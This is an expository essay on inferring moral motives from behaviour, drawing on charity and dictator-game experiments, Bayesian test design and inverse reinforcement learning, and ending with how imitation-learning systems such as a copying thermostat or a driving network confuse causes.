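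Running such a test on made-up shoppers who have no habits would show how demanding it is. Auer did something similar by randomly altering the households' prices and quantities. Among households whose prices fitted the model, the altered purchases were almost as consistent with stable preferences as the real ones, so passing this part of the test is little evidence of how a household makes its choices.

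A stronger test needs a prediction that could easily be wrong. Auer gives an invented example of a one-period tax on sugar. A consumer whose past sugar consumption makes her want more cuts her consumption from 2 units to 1.8 during the tax. In the next period, after the tax has ended, she consumes 2.9 units instead of the 3 she would have consumed if there had been no tax, so half of the reduction carries over. Without the effect of past consumption, she would return immediately to her usual amount, and if she had only put off buying until the tax ended, she would buy more than usual.

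## Separating moral motives from reputation, pressure and self-interest

Suppose the woman who gives to the charity collector could either give or keep her money, knows what the charity does, and isn't acting out of habit. Her motive may still not be moral. She may want her neighbours to think well of her, find it awkward to refuse someone on her doorstep, or expect a favour in return. She may want to stop thinking about sick children, or she may enjoy giving.

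An experimenter can test for each of these motives by changing the circumstance it depends on.

| Possible motive | What the experimenter changes | What she does if this is her only motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | Nobody can find out whether she gave | Stops giving |
| Discomfort at refusing | She can avoid being asked | Avoids the collector |
| Expected return | She will never deal with the recipient again | Stops giving |
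| Distress at the sight of suffering | She can easily stop seeing it | Looks away |
| Pleasure in giving | Another donor will make up whatever she doesn't give | Keeps giving |

In the first four rows, someone who cares about the children would carry on giving. In the last row she would stop, because the children get the same amount either way.

### A warning that the collector is coming

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier tried to separate people who want to give from people who don't want to refuse. Their fundraisers visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago to raise money for a well-liked local children's hospital or a little-known research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, usually giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer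 with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

People who want to give can be expected to try to be home when a collector comes, or to send money if they can't be. Those who give only because they find it hard to say no are likely to avoid answering the door, and they have no reason to send anything.

Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The flyer lowered this by about 4 percentage points, and the flyer with a box by about 10. The plain flyer didn't change the share of households that gave, perhaps because the willing givers it brought in offset the reluctant ones it drove away. The box cut that share by about 2 points, from 7% for the hospital and 5% for the research centre. Almost all the fall was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household in the study gave by post or online.

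Other explanations fit less well. If the flyer had made the charities look bad, large gifts should have fallen too. If people had wanted to give but disliked talking to strangers, more of them should have sent money. However, the evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on opening doors. In the raw figures for the hospital, more households gave with the box than with no flyer. The fall appears only after the researchers adjust for the solicitor, day and place, which they had to do because they didn't run every version in every period. Even then, it is statistically significant only when they combine the two charities.

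To measure the discomfort of refusing in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues also offered households up to $10 to answer a survey, and recorded how much more often people came to the door when offered money. They estimated the discomfort at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. Their model assumes that the discomfort shrinks steadily as the gift grows and disappears at $10, so each dollar given to the hospital removes about 38 cents' worth of discomfort. On these estimates, someone with no wish to help wouldn't give at all, because she would lose more money than the relief was worth to her. Pressure gets people who care a little to give when they otherwise wouldn't, or to give more than they would like. About half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit.

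The experiment can't show whether the willing donors gave out of concern for the children, enjoyment of giving or a wish for prestige, because DellaVigna and colleagues didn't design it to distinguish these motives. In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), they expect similar results for phone appeals and charity banquets, but less so for letters, which are easier to ignore.

### Wanting to look fair

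Laboratory games can measure giving without a collector. The Dutch participants who gave away nearly half of their points in the dictator game knew that recipients could not reject their offers, but they may have wanted to look fair.

A dislike of inequality can explain an even split only if it is strong. Giving away a dollar narrows the gap between two people by two dollars, so a person will do it only if each dollar of the gap bothers her more than losing 50 cents would. Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, report Julio Rotemberg's objection that this much altruism is implausible. Cooper and Kagel find it more likely that people who split evenly are following a social norm to appear fair, as James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim had argued. Andreoni and Bernheim tested this by sometimes replacing the dictator's choice with a fixed, unfair split, without telling the recipient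 whether they had done so. The more often they did this, the fewer dictators split evenly and the more chose that same unfair split, since the recipient couldn't blame them for it.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let people avoid learning how their choice affected someone else. In the basic game, option A paid the chooser $6 and another person $1, and option B paid each of them $5. B was chosen by 74% of people. In a second version, the chooser still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin toss had decided whether the other person's payments were the same as before or swapped. The chooser could find out by clicking a button, for free. About half didn't click. When the original payments applied, everyone who hadn't clicked took A, and only 37% of all choosers took B.

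Someone who prefers $5 each to $6 for herself and $1 for the other person should click to see the payments. If they are the original ones, she can choose B, and if they have been switched, she can choose A, which is then best for both. So a preference about who gets how much can't explain why so many people didn't click. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many of the people who were fair in the basic game mainly disliked appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

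Another explanation is that clicking is a nuisance. Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment with paper folders, so that learning the payments took no more effort than not learning them. Players took their cash from envelopes, and not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, but the sample was tiny. The percentages fit seven people out of nine and two out of nine. For those numbers, the reported p-value of 0.028 is correct only for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.057.

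Larger studies have found the same pattern, but not always. In a very similar experiment by Lind and colleagues, 78% of people chose to learn the payments, and selfish choices didn't rise significantly, according to an entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The result is known to be sensitive to how the experimenter presents the choice, according to the same entry.

The main dispute is now about why people stay ignorant. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, replicated the original result in four studies and added a version in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. Choosers in that version had no money of their own at stake, so those who wanted to look or feel fair could learn the payments and choose accordingly without losing anything. Many still didn't look. If 50% of people stay ignorant when their own money is at stake and 40% do so when it isn't,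 concern for their image can explain only a fifth of the ignorance. Using data from 4,626 people, Exley and Kessler put the actual share at no more than 19–34%. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion, or a wish not to choose between two people's interests.

So staying ignorant is weak evidence that any particular person is protecting her image, because she may not have thought about it. The experiments still show that generosity in the basic game is poor evidence of a firm concern for the other person, because many people stop being generous when there is a small obstacle.

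### How the method of asking changes the answer

If people care about their image, the method an experimenter uses to measure their morality can change the result. *Eliciting Moral Preferences* (Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk, Luca Henkel and Jean Tirole, 2020) compares two common methods. In the direct method, a person makes one choice, such as between taking €100 and having the experimenter make a donation. With a price list, she chooses between the donation and each of many amounts of money, and the experimenter picks one amount at random and carries out her choice for it.

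The direct method and the price list should give the same result for someone who does not care about her image. Someone who does care will exaggerate her generosity under both. Bénabou and colleagues' model predicts that she will exaggerate more under the direct method if her image concerns are weak, and more under the price list if they are strong.

A price list can be very misleading when image matters a lot. Suppose a donation is worth €80 to a woman who wants to look as if she wouldn't give it up at any price. If the experimenter offers her €200 directly, refusing costs her €120. If the amount is instead drawn from a price list on which every amount from €0 to €200 is equally likely, refusing them all costs her only €36 on average, because the amount drawn is often low. An observer would then think she would refuse any price, although she would accept €81 if her image weren't at stake.

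Bénabou and colleagues tested the prediction on nearly 700 people, who chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation expected to save one human life. They varied the method and how visible the decision was. As predicted, which method made people look more moral depended on how visible their choices were. A researcher who compares two groups should therefore use the same method and the same degree of privacy for both. Even then, the comparison could mislead if one group cares more about its image.

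### Escaping the sight of suffering

A person may also help to stop feeling upset by someone else's pain. If so, leaving should work as well for her as helping. Daniel Batson and colleagues used this idea in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). They showed 44 female students a video of a woman called Elaine, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks in the next room. After two of ten rounds, the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half of the students knew they could leave at once if they refused, while the others would have to watch the remaining rounds. To vary the students' sympathy, Batson and colleagues told some that Elaine's values and interests were like their own, and others that hers were different.

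| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% took her place | 64% took her place |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% took her place | 82% took her place |

Students who thought Elaine was different from them mostly helped only if they couldn't get away. Those who thought she was similar helped in either case. This is good evidence that the second group weren't helping just so they could stop watching, although each condition had only 11 people.

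But leaving a room doesn't stop a person from thinking about what she saw. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) argued that people who feel sympathy also feel sad, and help to cheer themselves up. They gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would hold their mood steady for a while, so that they would not expect helping to improve it. Sympathetic participants who were told this helped less. Batson and colleagues replied in 1989 with experiments in which participants expected their mood to improve soon whether or not they helped. Those who felt sympathy still helped at a high rate.

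In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection, that help isn't selfless if the helper in some way sees herself in Elaine. Sympathy tends to come with a sense of oneness with the other person, and once they accounted for that sense, sympathy no longer predicted helping. The objection is partly a matter of definition. Under most definitions, including the one used here, someone who suffers with a friend and gives up her own comfort to end the friend's pain is moved by the friend's good.

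### When a gift makes no difference

Enjoyment of giving, which economists call warm glow, is hard to remove because it comes with every gift. Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) removed the benefit to the charity instead. They told participants that for every dollar a participant gave, the experimenters would give the charity a dollar less, so the charity would receive a fixed sum. About 57% of participants still gave something, and the average gift was 20% of the money they had.

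Some people therefore give for reasons other than the effect on the charity, unless they misunderstood the rules. They may still care about that effect, and might have given much more if it had been real. A gift isn't selfish just because the giver enjoys making it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler pointed out that people usually get pleasure from something because they already want it. A woman who didn't care whether sick children recovered would have little reason to feel pleased about paying for their treatment.

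### Does giving follow a stable preference?

Andreoni and John Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether people's generosity is consistent enough to count as a preference. They had 176 students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, and varied how much a token was worth to each person. In one decision, the student had 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she kept it or 3 points to her partner if she gave it away. In another, a token was worth 3 points to her and 1 to her partner.

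Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a person who chooses outcome A when she could have had B cannot consistently choose B when she could have had A and something left over. The axiom also rules out longer chains of such choices. In both decisions above, a student could choose 30 points each. She breaks the rule if she takes more than 30 points for herself when giving is cheap and less than 30 when it is expensive. For example, she breaks it if she keeps all 40 tokens in the first decision and gives them all away in the second.

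Over 98% of the students made consistent or nearly consistent choices, whereas someone choosing at random would usually have failed to do so. About 23% always kept everything, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% always gave the tokens to whichever person got more from them. Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits (2007) later used a harder test, giving each participant 50 such decisions, and again found that most people were close to consistent.

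This rules out random giving in these games, but it doesn't show that people's preference is moral. A completely selfish person would pass the test, and so would someone who enjoys making her partner poorer. A student who always splits evenly because she wants the experimenter to think well of her will take 30 points in both decisions, as would someone who believes in equality. The test compares choices at different prices in one setting, so any motive that stays the same throughout that setting looks like part of a preference about how much money other people get. To detect such a motive, the experimenter has to change the setting. Many people in the hidden-information game would also pass the test if prices varied, yet still become less generous once they could avoid knowing the result of their choice.

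### Inferring several motives at once

Even within a stable preference, several motives can favour the same choice. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2026), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, try to separate four of them: interest in one's own payoff, concern for the other person's payoff, dislike of being behind and dislike of being ahead. In simplified form, an outcome is worth

U = V_self × (own payoff) + V_other × (other's payoff) − α × (how far behind she is) − β × (how far ahead she is)

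The full version adds three exponents, which let large amounts count for more or less than in proportion to their size. The observer begins with a range of possible weights and, after each choice, raises the probability of the weights that made that choice likely under the softmax rule.

When people divide a fixed sum, their choices can't show whether they want to help the recipient or narrow the gap between them, because every dollar given away does both. A better test gives the chooser 3 points either way and lets them decide whether the other person gets 3 or 5. Someone who values the other's payoff picks 5, someone who dislikes being behind picks 3, and someone who only dislikes being ahead has no preference. Stanley and colleagues therefore drew all the payoffs at random from 1 to 5 points. In their main experiment, 73 students alternated between making such choices and predicting each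 other's.

To test the method, they simulated people with known weights, each making 60 choices, and compared the estimates with the true values. The correlation was 0.86 for concern for the other person and 0.83 for self-interest. It was lower for dislike of being behind (0.71) and of being ahead (0.60), and as low as 0.37 for the exponents. The method can therefore rank people by altruism fairly well, but it is much less reliable for telling whether a particular person dislikes being ahead.

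In a separate experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer characters with fixed motives. The model described the changes in their predictions better than any of more than 15,000 models that sort characters into a few types. This is evidence about how people judge motives, but it doesn't show that their judgements are right.

The 73 students put an average weight of 0.68 on their own payoff and 0.05 on the other person's. Their dislike of being ahead averaged 0.26, so most of their willingness to help seems to have depended on the other person being worse off. A third of the students put a negative weight on the other person's payoff.

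Stanley and colleagues also report that people value their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. That figure comes from only 30 students, after excluding those with negative weights, and it is an average of ratios, which a few people with almost no altruism can raise sharply. On average, the same students put 75.5% of the combined weight on their own payoff, a ratio of about three to one.

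The model omits reputation, self-image and reciprocity by design. The students met the same partners repeatedly and knew how likely they were to meet again, so some of the measured concern for others may be hope of a return. They also played for points and received course credit, so they gave up little by being kind or spiteful. The choice of formula matters too, because when a formula has no term for a motive, that motive's influence shows up in the weight on another. The formula Andreoni and Miller used to describe their own students ranked 255th out of 526 in fitting these data. For 37 of the 73 students in this study, a different formula fitted better than the overall winner.

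### When the test changes the motive

All these tests assume that the experimenter can change an incentive without changing the person's values. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes the best-known case in which this assumption seems to have failed. They studied ten nurseries in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the nurseries introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents almost doubled in those nurseries but didn't rise in the other four. It stayed high after the six nurseries dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

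The usual explanation is that parents had been punctual out of consideration for the teachers, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. If so, an observer who had used the fine to measure that consideration would have destroyed some of it. But Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what the nursery would do if they were often late, and may have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. In that case their values hadn't changed, and only a false belief had kept them punctual. Either explanation fits the fact that lateness continued after the fine ended. To test between them, a nursery could tell some parents that it never takes action over lateness, without fining anyone.

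The results of another of their experiments are harder to explain by what people learned about penalties. Unpaid students collecting door to door for charity raised an average of 239 shekels. Those promised 1% of what they raised collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219, although the payment didn't come out of the donations.

However, rewards and fines don't generally backfire. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of incentives for blood donors and found that 18 of 19 types of reward increased donations. A sensible precaution is to record what people do without payment, then offer money to a randomly chosen group, and later withdraw the offer to see whether behaviour returns to its earlier level.

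### Duty and sympathy

Suppose the woman passes every test. She gives when nobody can find out, stays in when a flyer warns her, looks up the consequences of her choices, and stops giving when her gift would make no difference. She might act from sympathy for the children or from a belief that she ought to help them. Both motives are moral under the definition used here, but Kant would distinguish them, because he denied moral worth to the philanthropist who helps out of natural sympathy.

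Varying the price of giving won't necessarily show an observer whether someone gives from sympathy or duty. Suppose sympathy makes each dollar of benefit to a child worth 50 cents to one woman, so she gives whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. Another woman feels nothing in particular, but believes she has a duty to help in the same cases. They will make the same choices at every price, in public and in private. If they are equally prone to slips, their mistakes will look alike too.

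Checking whether people still help when they feel less sympathy can sometimes help distinguish duty from sympathy. Kant imagines a philanthropist who still helps others after grief has extinguished his feeling for them. An experimenter could try a milder version by showing some donors a photograph of a child and others only a description of the same need. If a donor gives more because of the photograph, she is probably acting at least partly from sympathy. The test separates typical cases of duty and sympathy but not all, because a dutiful person might take the photograph as a sign that the need is real, and some people's sympathy may be steady enough not to need a picture.

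Some philosophers would see this as a limit of behavioural evidence. There is a fact about why she gave, and it can matter even when it changes nothing she does. Michael Stocker (1976) describes a hospital patient who is delighted by a friend's visits until learning that the friend comes only out of duty. The patient has reason to be disappointed even though the visits were the same.

The other view is that a difference which could never affect behaviour has no practical importance. Stanley and colleagues define character as a "projected policy", meaning what someone would do across the morally relevant situations she might face. By that definition, two women who would act alike in all those situations have the same character, whatever they feel. This view is reasonable for anyone who only has to decide whom to trust.

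An observer sees what a person does in only some situations. Duty and sympathy may both explain that behaviour but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A woman who helps out of sympathy may do less for people she never sees or doesn't like, while a woman who helps out of duty may stop if someone convinces her that she has no obligation. Anyone who relies on a helper in those situations has a practical reason to find out which motive she has.

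## Running the tests in order: a worked case with numbers

The tests for constraint, ignorance and habit each target one explanation, so an observer who runs all three on the diner needs a way to combine the results, such as Bayes' rule. All the numbers about the diner in this section are invented. A real observer would have to estimate them, for instance from how other diners respond.

### Three tests

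Suppose the observer gives each of the four explanations (value, constraint, habit and ignorance) a starting probability of 25%. First, the canteen sells meat at the price of the vegetarian dish for one day. This test is realistic because meat often costs more. For example, *Impact of increasing the relative availability of meat-free options on food selection* describes a University of Oxford cafeteria where meat-free meals are normally cheaper. After the meat price goes back up, a colleague tells the diner about the meat counter. Finally, the canteen moves its counters around, so that she has to choose afresh.

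The table shows how likely she is to keep taking the vegetarian dish after each change if the explanation at the top of the column is true.

| What changes | She objects to how farmers keep animals | She can't afford meat | She chooses by habit | She doesn't know about the meat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal prices | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A colleague tells her about the counter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
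| New layout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| She stays all three times (product) | 0.729 | 0.162 | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Probability of the explanation if she does | 59% | 13% | 15% | 13% |

Because the explanations start out equally likely, the probability of each is its product divided by the sum of all four products, 1.245. For value this gives 0.729/1.245, or 59%. Multiplying assumes that, under any one explanation, the result of one test doesn't affect the chances in the next.

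### Why three passes leave so much doubt

Of 1,000 diners, 250 of each type, about 311 would pass all three tests, and 129 of those would have no objection to animal farming. Each test removes most of one group and leaves the other two nearly intact. Some members of the targeted group also pass, perhaps because they didn't notice the new price or weren't listening to the colleague.

Improving the tests would help more than repeating the same one for more days. A diner who didn't notice the price on Monday may not notice it on Tuesday either. If the observer made sure she had seen the price and understood where the meat was, and the new layout completely removed her old route, the chance that the targeted diner stays might fall to 5% in each test. Three passes would then raise the probability of value to 87%.

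The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the observer had begun with 10% for value and 30% for each of the others, three passes would raise value to only 32%.

We learn more if she switches to meat than if she passes a test. The next table shows the probabilities if she keeps her choice until the named change and then takes meat.

| Change at which she first switches | Value | Constraint | Habit | Ignorance |
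| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal prices | 8% | 67% | 17% | 8% |
| A colleague tells her about the counter | 9% | 2% | 16% | 73% |
| New layout | 14% | 3% | 79% | 3% |

One switch is enough to make constraint, ignorance or habit the leading explanation, while passing the price test raises the probability of value only from 25% to 32%. These three tests can support value only by making the other explanations less likely. To support it more directly, the observer needs a test in which someone acting on the value would be expected to change their behaviour.

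### Animals, colleagues or health

The 59% for value also covers motives other than concern for animals. A diner who wants her vegan colleagues' approval, or who thinks meat is bad for her heart, would be just as likely to pass all three tests. Suppose the observer splits the 59% equally among concern for animals, approval and health, about 20% each.

The observer can test whether she wants her colleagues' approval by seeing what she eats on a day when they are away. Suppose she then takes the vegetarian dish with probability 0.3 if she wants their approval, 0.8 if she chooses by habit and 0.9 otherwise. If she takes it, the probability that she wants approval falls to 8%, while the probabilities that her motive is concern for animals or health rise to 23% each.

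This test works only if her colleagues favour vegetarian food. *Meat consumption among different social groups and specific options for reducing it*, a literature review, cites British data showing that people are more likely to eat meat in company. If the diner's colleagues eat meat, the vegetarian dish is easier to choose when she is alone, so her staying with it is weak evidence about her motive.

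Health needs a separate test because meat affects her heart whether or not anyone is watching. In *Health, environmental, and animal rights motives for vegetarian eating*, Hopwood, Bleidorn and colleagues (2020) developed a 15-item questionnaire to measure the three motives separately, and found that health was the most common reason non-vegetarians would consider a vegetarian diet.

To separate health from concern for animals, the canteen could start buying its meat from farms she approves of and tell her so, keeping the price and recipe the same. This would remove her objection to how the animals are kept, but the meat would be no better for her heart. Her colleague has already told her about the meat, so she wouldn't be learning of it from the canteen's news.

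Suppose the chance that she stays with the vegetarian dish is 0.3 if she cares about the animals, 0.8 if she chooses by habit and 0.9 otherwise. If she switches, the probability that she cares about the animals rises from 23% to 63%. If she stays, it falls to 9%, and health is then the most likely explanation, at 28%.

### Choosing the next test

A test can separate explanations only if they disagree about its result. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the usual way to measure this disagreement, called expected information gain. It is the amount by which the observer can expect a test to reduce uncertainty about the explanations. For a test with two possible results,

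expected gain = h(average prediction) − average of h(each prediction)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p, and the averages weight each explanation by its current probability.

At the start, the uncertainty across the four explanations of the diner's behaviour is 2 bits. The expected gain is 0.881 − 0.595 = 0.286 bits for both the price test and the information test, and 0.239 bits for the new layout. Each test is expected to remove less than a sixth of the uncertainty.

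Observers can recalculate after each result and pick the next test accordingly, which Rainforth and colleagues say usually works better than fixing all the tests in advance. Observers can also simulate people of each type beforehand to see whether a plan is worth carrying out, as *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends. The 1,000 imaginary diners are a simple version of such a simulation.

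Cost and harm also matter. Telling the diner about the counter costs nothing, while equalising prices costs the canteen money, so with equal expected gains it makes sense to tell her first. If she switches, the canteen may not need the price test. Falsely telling her that her usual dish contains chicken stock would test habit cheaply, but it would deceive her and might upset her badly if she has eaten the dish for a year.

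### When the learner picks the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which it watches someone act. They distinguish two reasons why behaviour leaves a reward function uncertain. The first is that the zero point and scale of the rewards can change without affecting what the person does. The second is that the environments observed so far haven't forced a choice that would separate two candidate reward functions. The learner can remove this second kind of uncertainty by choosing environments that force such a choice.

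If the learner can create any environment, it first compares outcomes in pairs to find the best and the worst. It then offers a choice between each other outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose the diner's favourite lunch is curry and her least favourite is liver. She prefers soup to a 50% chance of curry (and otherwise liver), but she prefers the gamble when the chance of curry is 75%. Soup is therefore worth between 0.5 and 0.75 to her, on a scale where liver is 0 and curry is 1. Each further choice can halve the range, so ten choices in total narrow it to about a thousandth. The learner can do this for all outcomes at once, so the number of environments it needs grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of outcomes and ε the permitted error.

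A real learner has fewer options. In a simulation, Amin and Singh's program could change a 10-by-10 maze only by adding walls. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The program chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, assuming the agent would respond in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, the program's largest error in estimating any square's value averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The best result from a single maze was an error of more than 5.

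The learner may also have no control over what people do. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person whose tasks change from day to day while her concerns, including moral principles, stay the same. If she keeps repeating similar tasks, the learner may never identify those concerns. But the paper proves a limit on how many times the learner will act badly enough on her behalf that she has to correct it.

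A later paper, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), proposes choosing the environment in which the learner's current best guess is likely to do worst. In one example, a maze has three goals and the demonstrator always walks to the nearest, so watching her in a single maze, however long, would reveal only that goal. After three mazes chosen by this rule, the program had found all three goals and most of the squares she avoided. Randomly placed walls didn't achieve this, and sometimes blocked every route to a goal.

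Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment from which the learner can still learn the most. In one test with 100 random mazes, their method did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. A demonstrator who wanders at random in such a maze shows that she doesn't prefer any of the other squares, though Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed these mazes as uninformative. Villin and colleagues also prove that if some part of the reward isn't revealed in any available environment, some error can remain however many demonstrations the learner sees. If the canteen can't get meat from farms the diner approves of, more price changes won't make up for that.

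All these methods assume that the person knows her environment and acts on fixed rewards, either optimally or with softmax noise. They therefore help to distinguish between the values she might hold, once the observer has accounted for ignorance and habit.

### How the calculation can mislead

Several causes can be present at once. Suppose the diner is short of money and also doesn't know about the meat. Equal prices don't affect her because she doesn't know, and being told doesn't affect her because the price has gone back up. If she stays with probability 0.9 each time, her product is 0.729, the same as for a diner who objects to animal farming. To tell the two diners apart, the canteen has to equalise the prices again after the colleague has told her.

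Engineers have the same problem with faulty circuits. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) describe a circuit with five components and one wrong output. The fault could lie in either of two single components or in either of two pairs. Their program keeps all these possibilities open and chooses the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty. The diner's four causes, alone or together, allow 15 combinations, but surveys often record only one cause. *Motivations matter*, for example, asked vegetarians for a single main reason, but *Insect Consumption Attitudes among Vegans, Non-Vegan Vegetarians, and Omnivores* reports that vegetarians typically add new reasons to their earlier ones over time.

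A change can also affect a choice in two ways. If meat suddenly costs less, the diner may suspect that it is about to go off. Suppose this suspicion gives a diner who couldn't afford meat a 0.6 chance of staying with the vegetarian dish, rather than 0.2. Three passes would then make value only 46% likely. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found this problem in surveys about imaginary countries, where calling a country a democracy also changed people's beliefs about where it was. They recommend checking beliefs that the change shouldn't affect, so the observer could ask diners how fresh they think the meat is. Giving people a reason for the change that was unrelated to anything else also helped, so the canteen could announce that it cuts the price of one dish each week, chosen by lot.

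Similarly, the new layout should move the dishes without changing what is on offer. In six English workplace cafeterias, replacing one meat meal with a vegetarian one made customers 41% more likely to choose a vegetarian meal, according to *The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales*.

Tests can alter the value they are meant to measure, as when payment weakens a wish to help. A week of cheap meat might give the diner a taste for meat, whereas De Kleer and Williams could assume that measuring a circuit doesn't change it. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, a meta-analysis, found that asking people about a behaviour shifted it by an average of 0.14 standard deviations among students and 0.05 among other people. These effects are small, but an observer who plans to interview the diner should first record what she does unprompted, and leave the tests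 most likely to change her until last.

The true explanation may also be missing from the list, and the calculation would still divide 100% among the explanations that are there. If the observer adds a fifth, that the diner dislikes the taste of meat, with the same starting probability as the others and a 0.9 chance of staying each time, concern for animals is only 37% likely after three passes. If the diner took meat after each of the three changes, the calculation would make habit 62% likely, even though habit gives that result a probability of less than 3%. It would be better to conclude that the list is incomplete.

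Choosing tests by expected information gain doesn't protect against this. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that a wrong model can favour tests that only look informative. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate score for tests that would reveal a failure of the model. An observer could test the diner this way by offering her meat that she can afford, knows about and has no ethical objection to, in a layout that breaks her routine. All four explanations predict that she will probably take it, so the test would do little to distinguish them. But if she keeps refusing, the observer should look for a fifth explanation.

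### Judging someone else's inference

Someone who reads that a person acted from a moral value, or from any other cause, can ask:

- Which explanations did the observer consider, and did they include dull ones such as price, taste and routine?
- What did each explanation predict, and did the observer write this down before seeing the result?
- Was there any test that the favoured explanation could have failed and its rivals passed?
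- During each test, did the person really have the other option, and did she know about it?
- Did the observer remove two possible causes together, or only one at a time?
- What else could the change have told her, and did anyone check?
- Did the observer record her behaviour before the testing began, and did it return to normal afterwards?
- How much does the conclusion change if the least certain number is wrong, or if the starting probabilities are different?
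- If the conclusion is that her motive was moral, which test ruled out approval, and which ruled out her own health or comfort?

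## How systems that learn by imitation get values wrong

The tests so far are for an observer who wants to know why someone acts. Many machines learn from people through imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce demonstrated actions without inferring why the demonstrator took them. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a program receives pairs of situations and actions and learns to predict the action from the situation.

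### A thermostat that copies its owner

Suppose a thermostat learns from how its owner sets the heating by hand. She keeps her father's bedroom at 21 degrees because she wants him to be comfortable, and the living room at 17 because she can't afford more. She turns the heating up at six because she used to get home then, although she now works from home. She leaves it on all night because she wrongly believes that reheating a cold house uses more energy. After a few weeks the thermostat reproduces all four settings and treats them alike, although the first came from a value, the second from a constraint, the third from a habit and the fourth from a false belief.

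This works well until something changes. If her father moves to another bedroom, the thermostat will heat the empty one. If the price of gas halves, the living room will stay at 17 degrees. She can correct each setting by hand, but that means demonstrating everything again.

Engineers usually test such a program on days they left out of the training data. Those days have the same gas price and sleeping arrangements as the training days, so the thermostat could match her settings 99% of the time and still fail after any of these changes.

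### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also fail when nothing outside it has changed, because its own actions affect what it observes next. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the program learns to brake when the light is on. A second program, trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered, learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

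An example with invented numbers shows why the first program passes its tests. Suppose the driver brakes for 4 seconds in every 80, the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the light in each picture shows whether she was braking in the one before. The rule "brake if the light is on" then matches what she does in 798 of 800 pictures, and is wrong only when she starts braking and when she stops. But on the road the light won't come on until the program brakes, so the program never brakes.

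De Haan and colleagues looked for this effect in five standard tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. All the networks predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on new data. The networks without the extra input approached the demonstrator's score as they got more demonstrations. The others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action made a network better at predicting the demonstrator's moves but worse at playing.

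Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in a realistic driving game. A program that knew the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in collisions alone wouldn't be convincing.

The remedy is to find out which inputs the demonstrator responds to. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of them. To choose between the sets, they can let the network act on different ones and see which get the best total score. Or they can ask the demonstrator what she would do in situations where the sets lead to the most different actions. For the car, one such situation is a pedestrian in the road with the brake light off.

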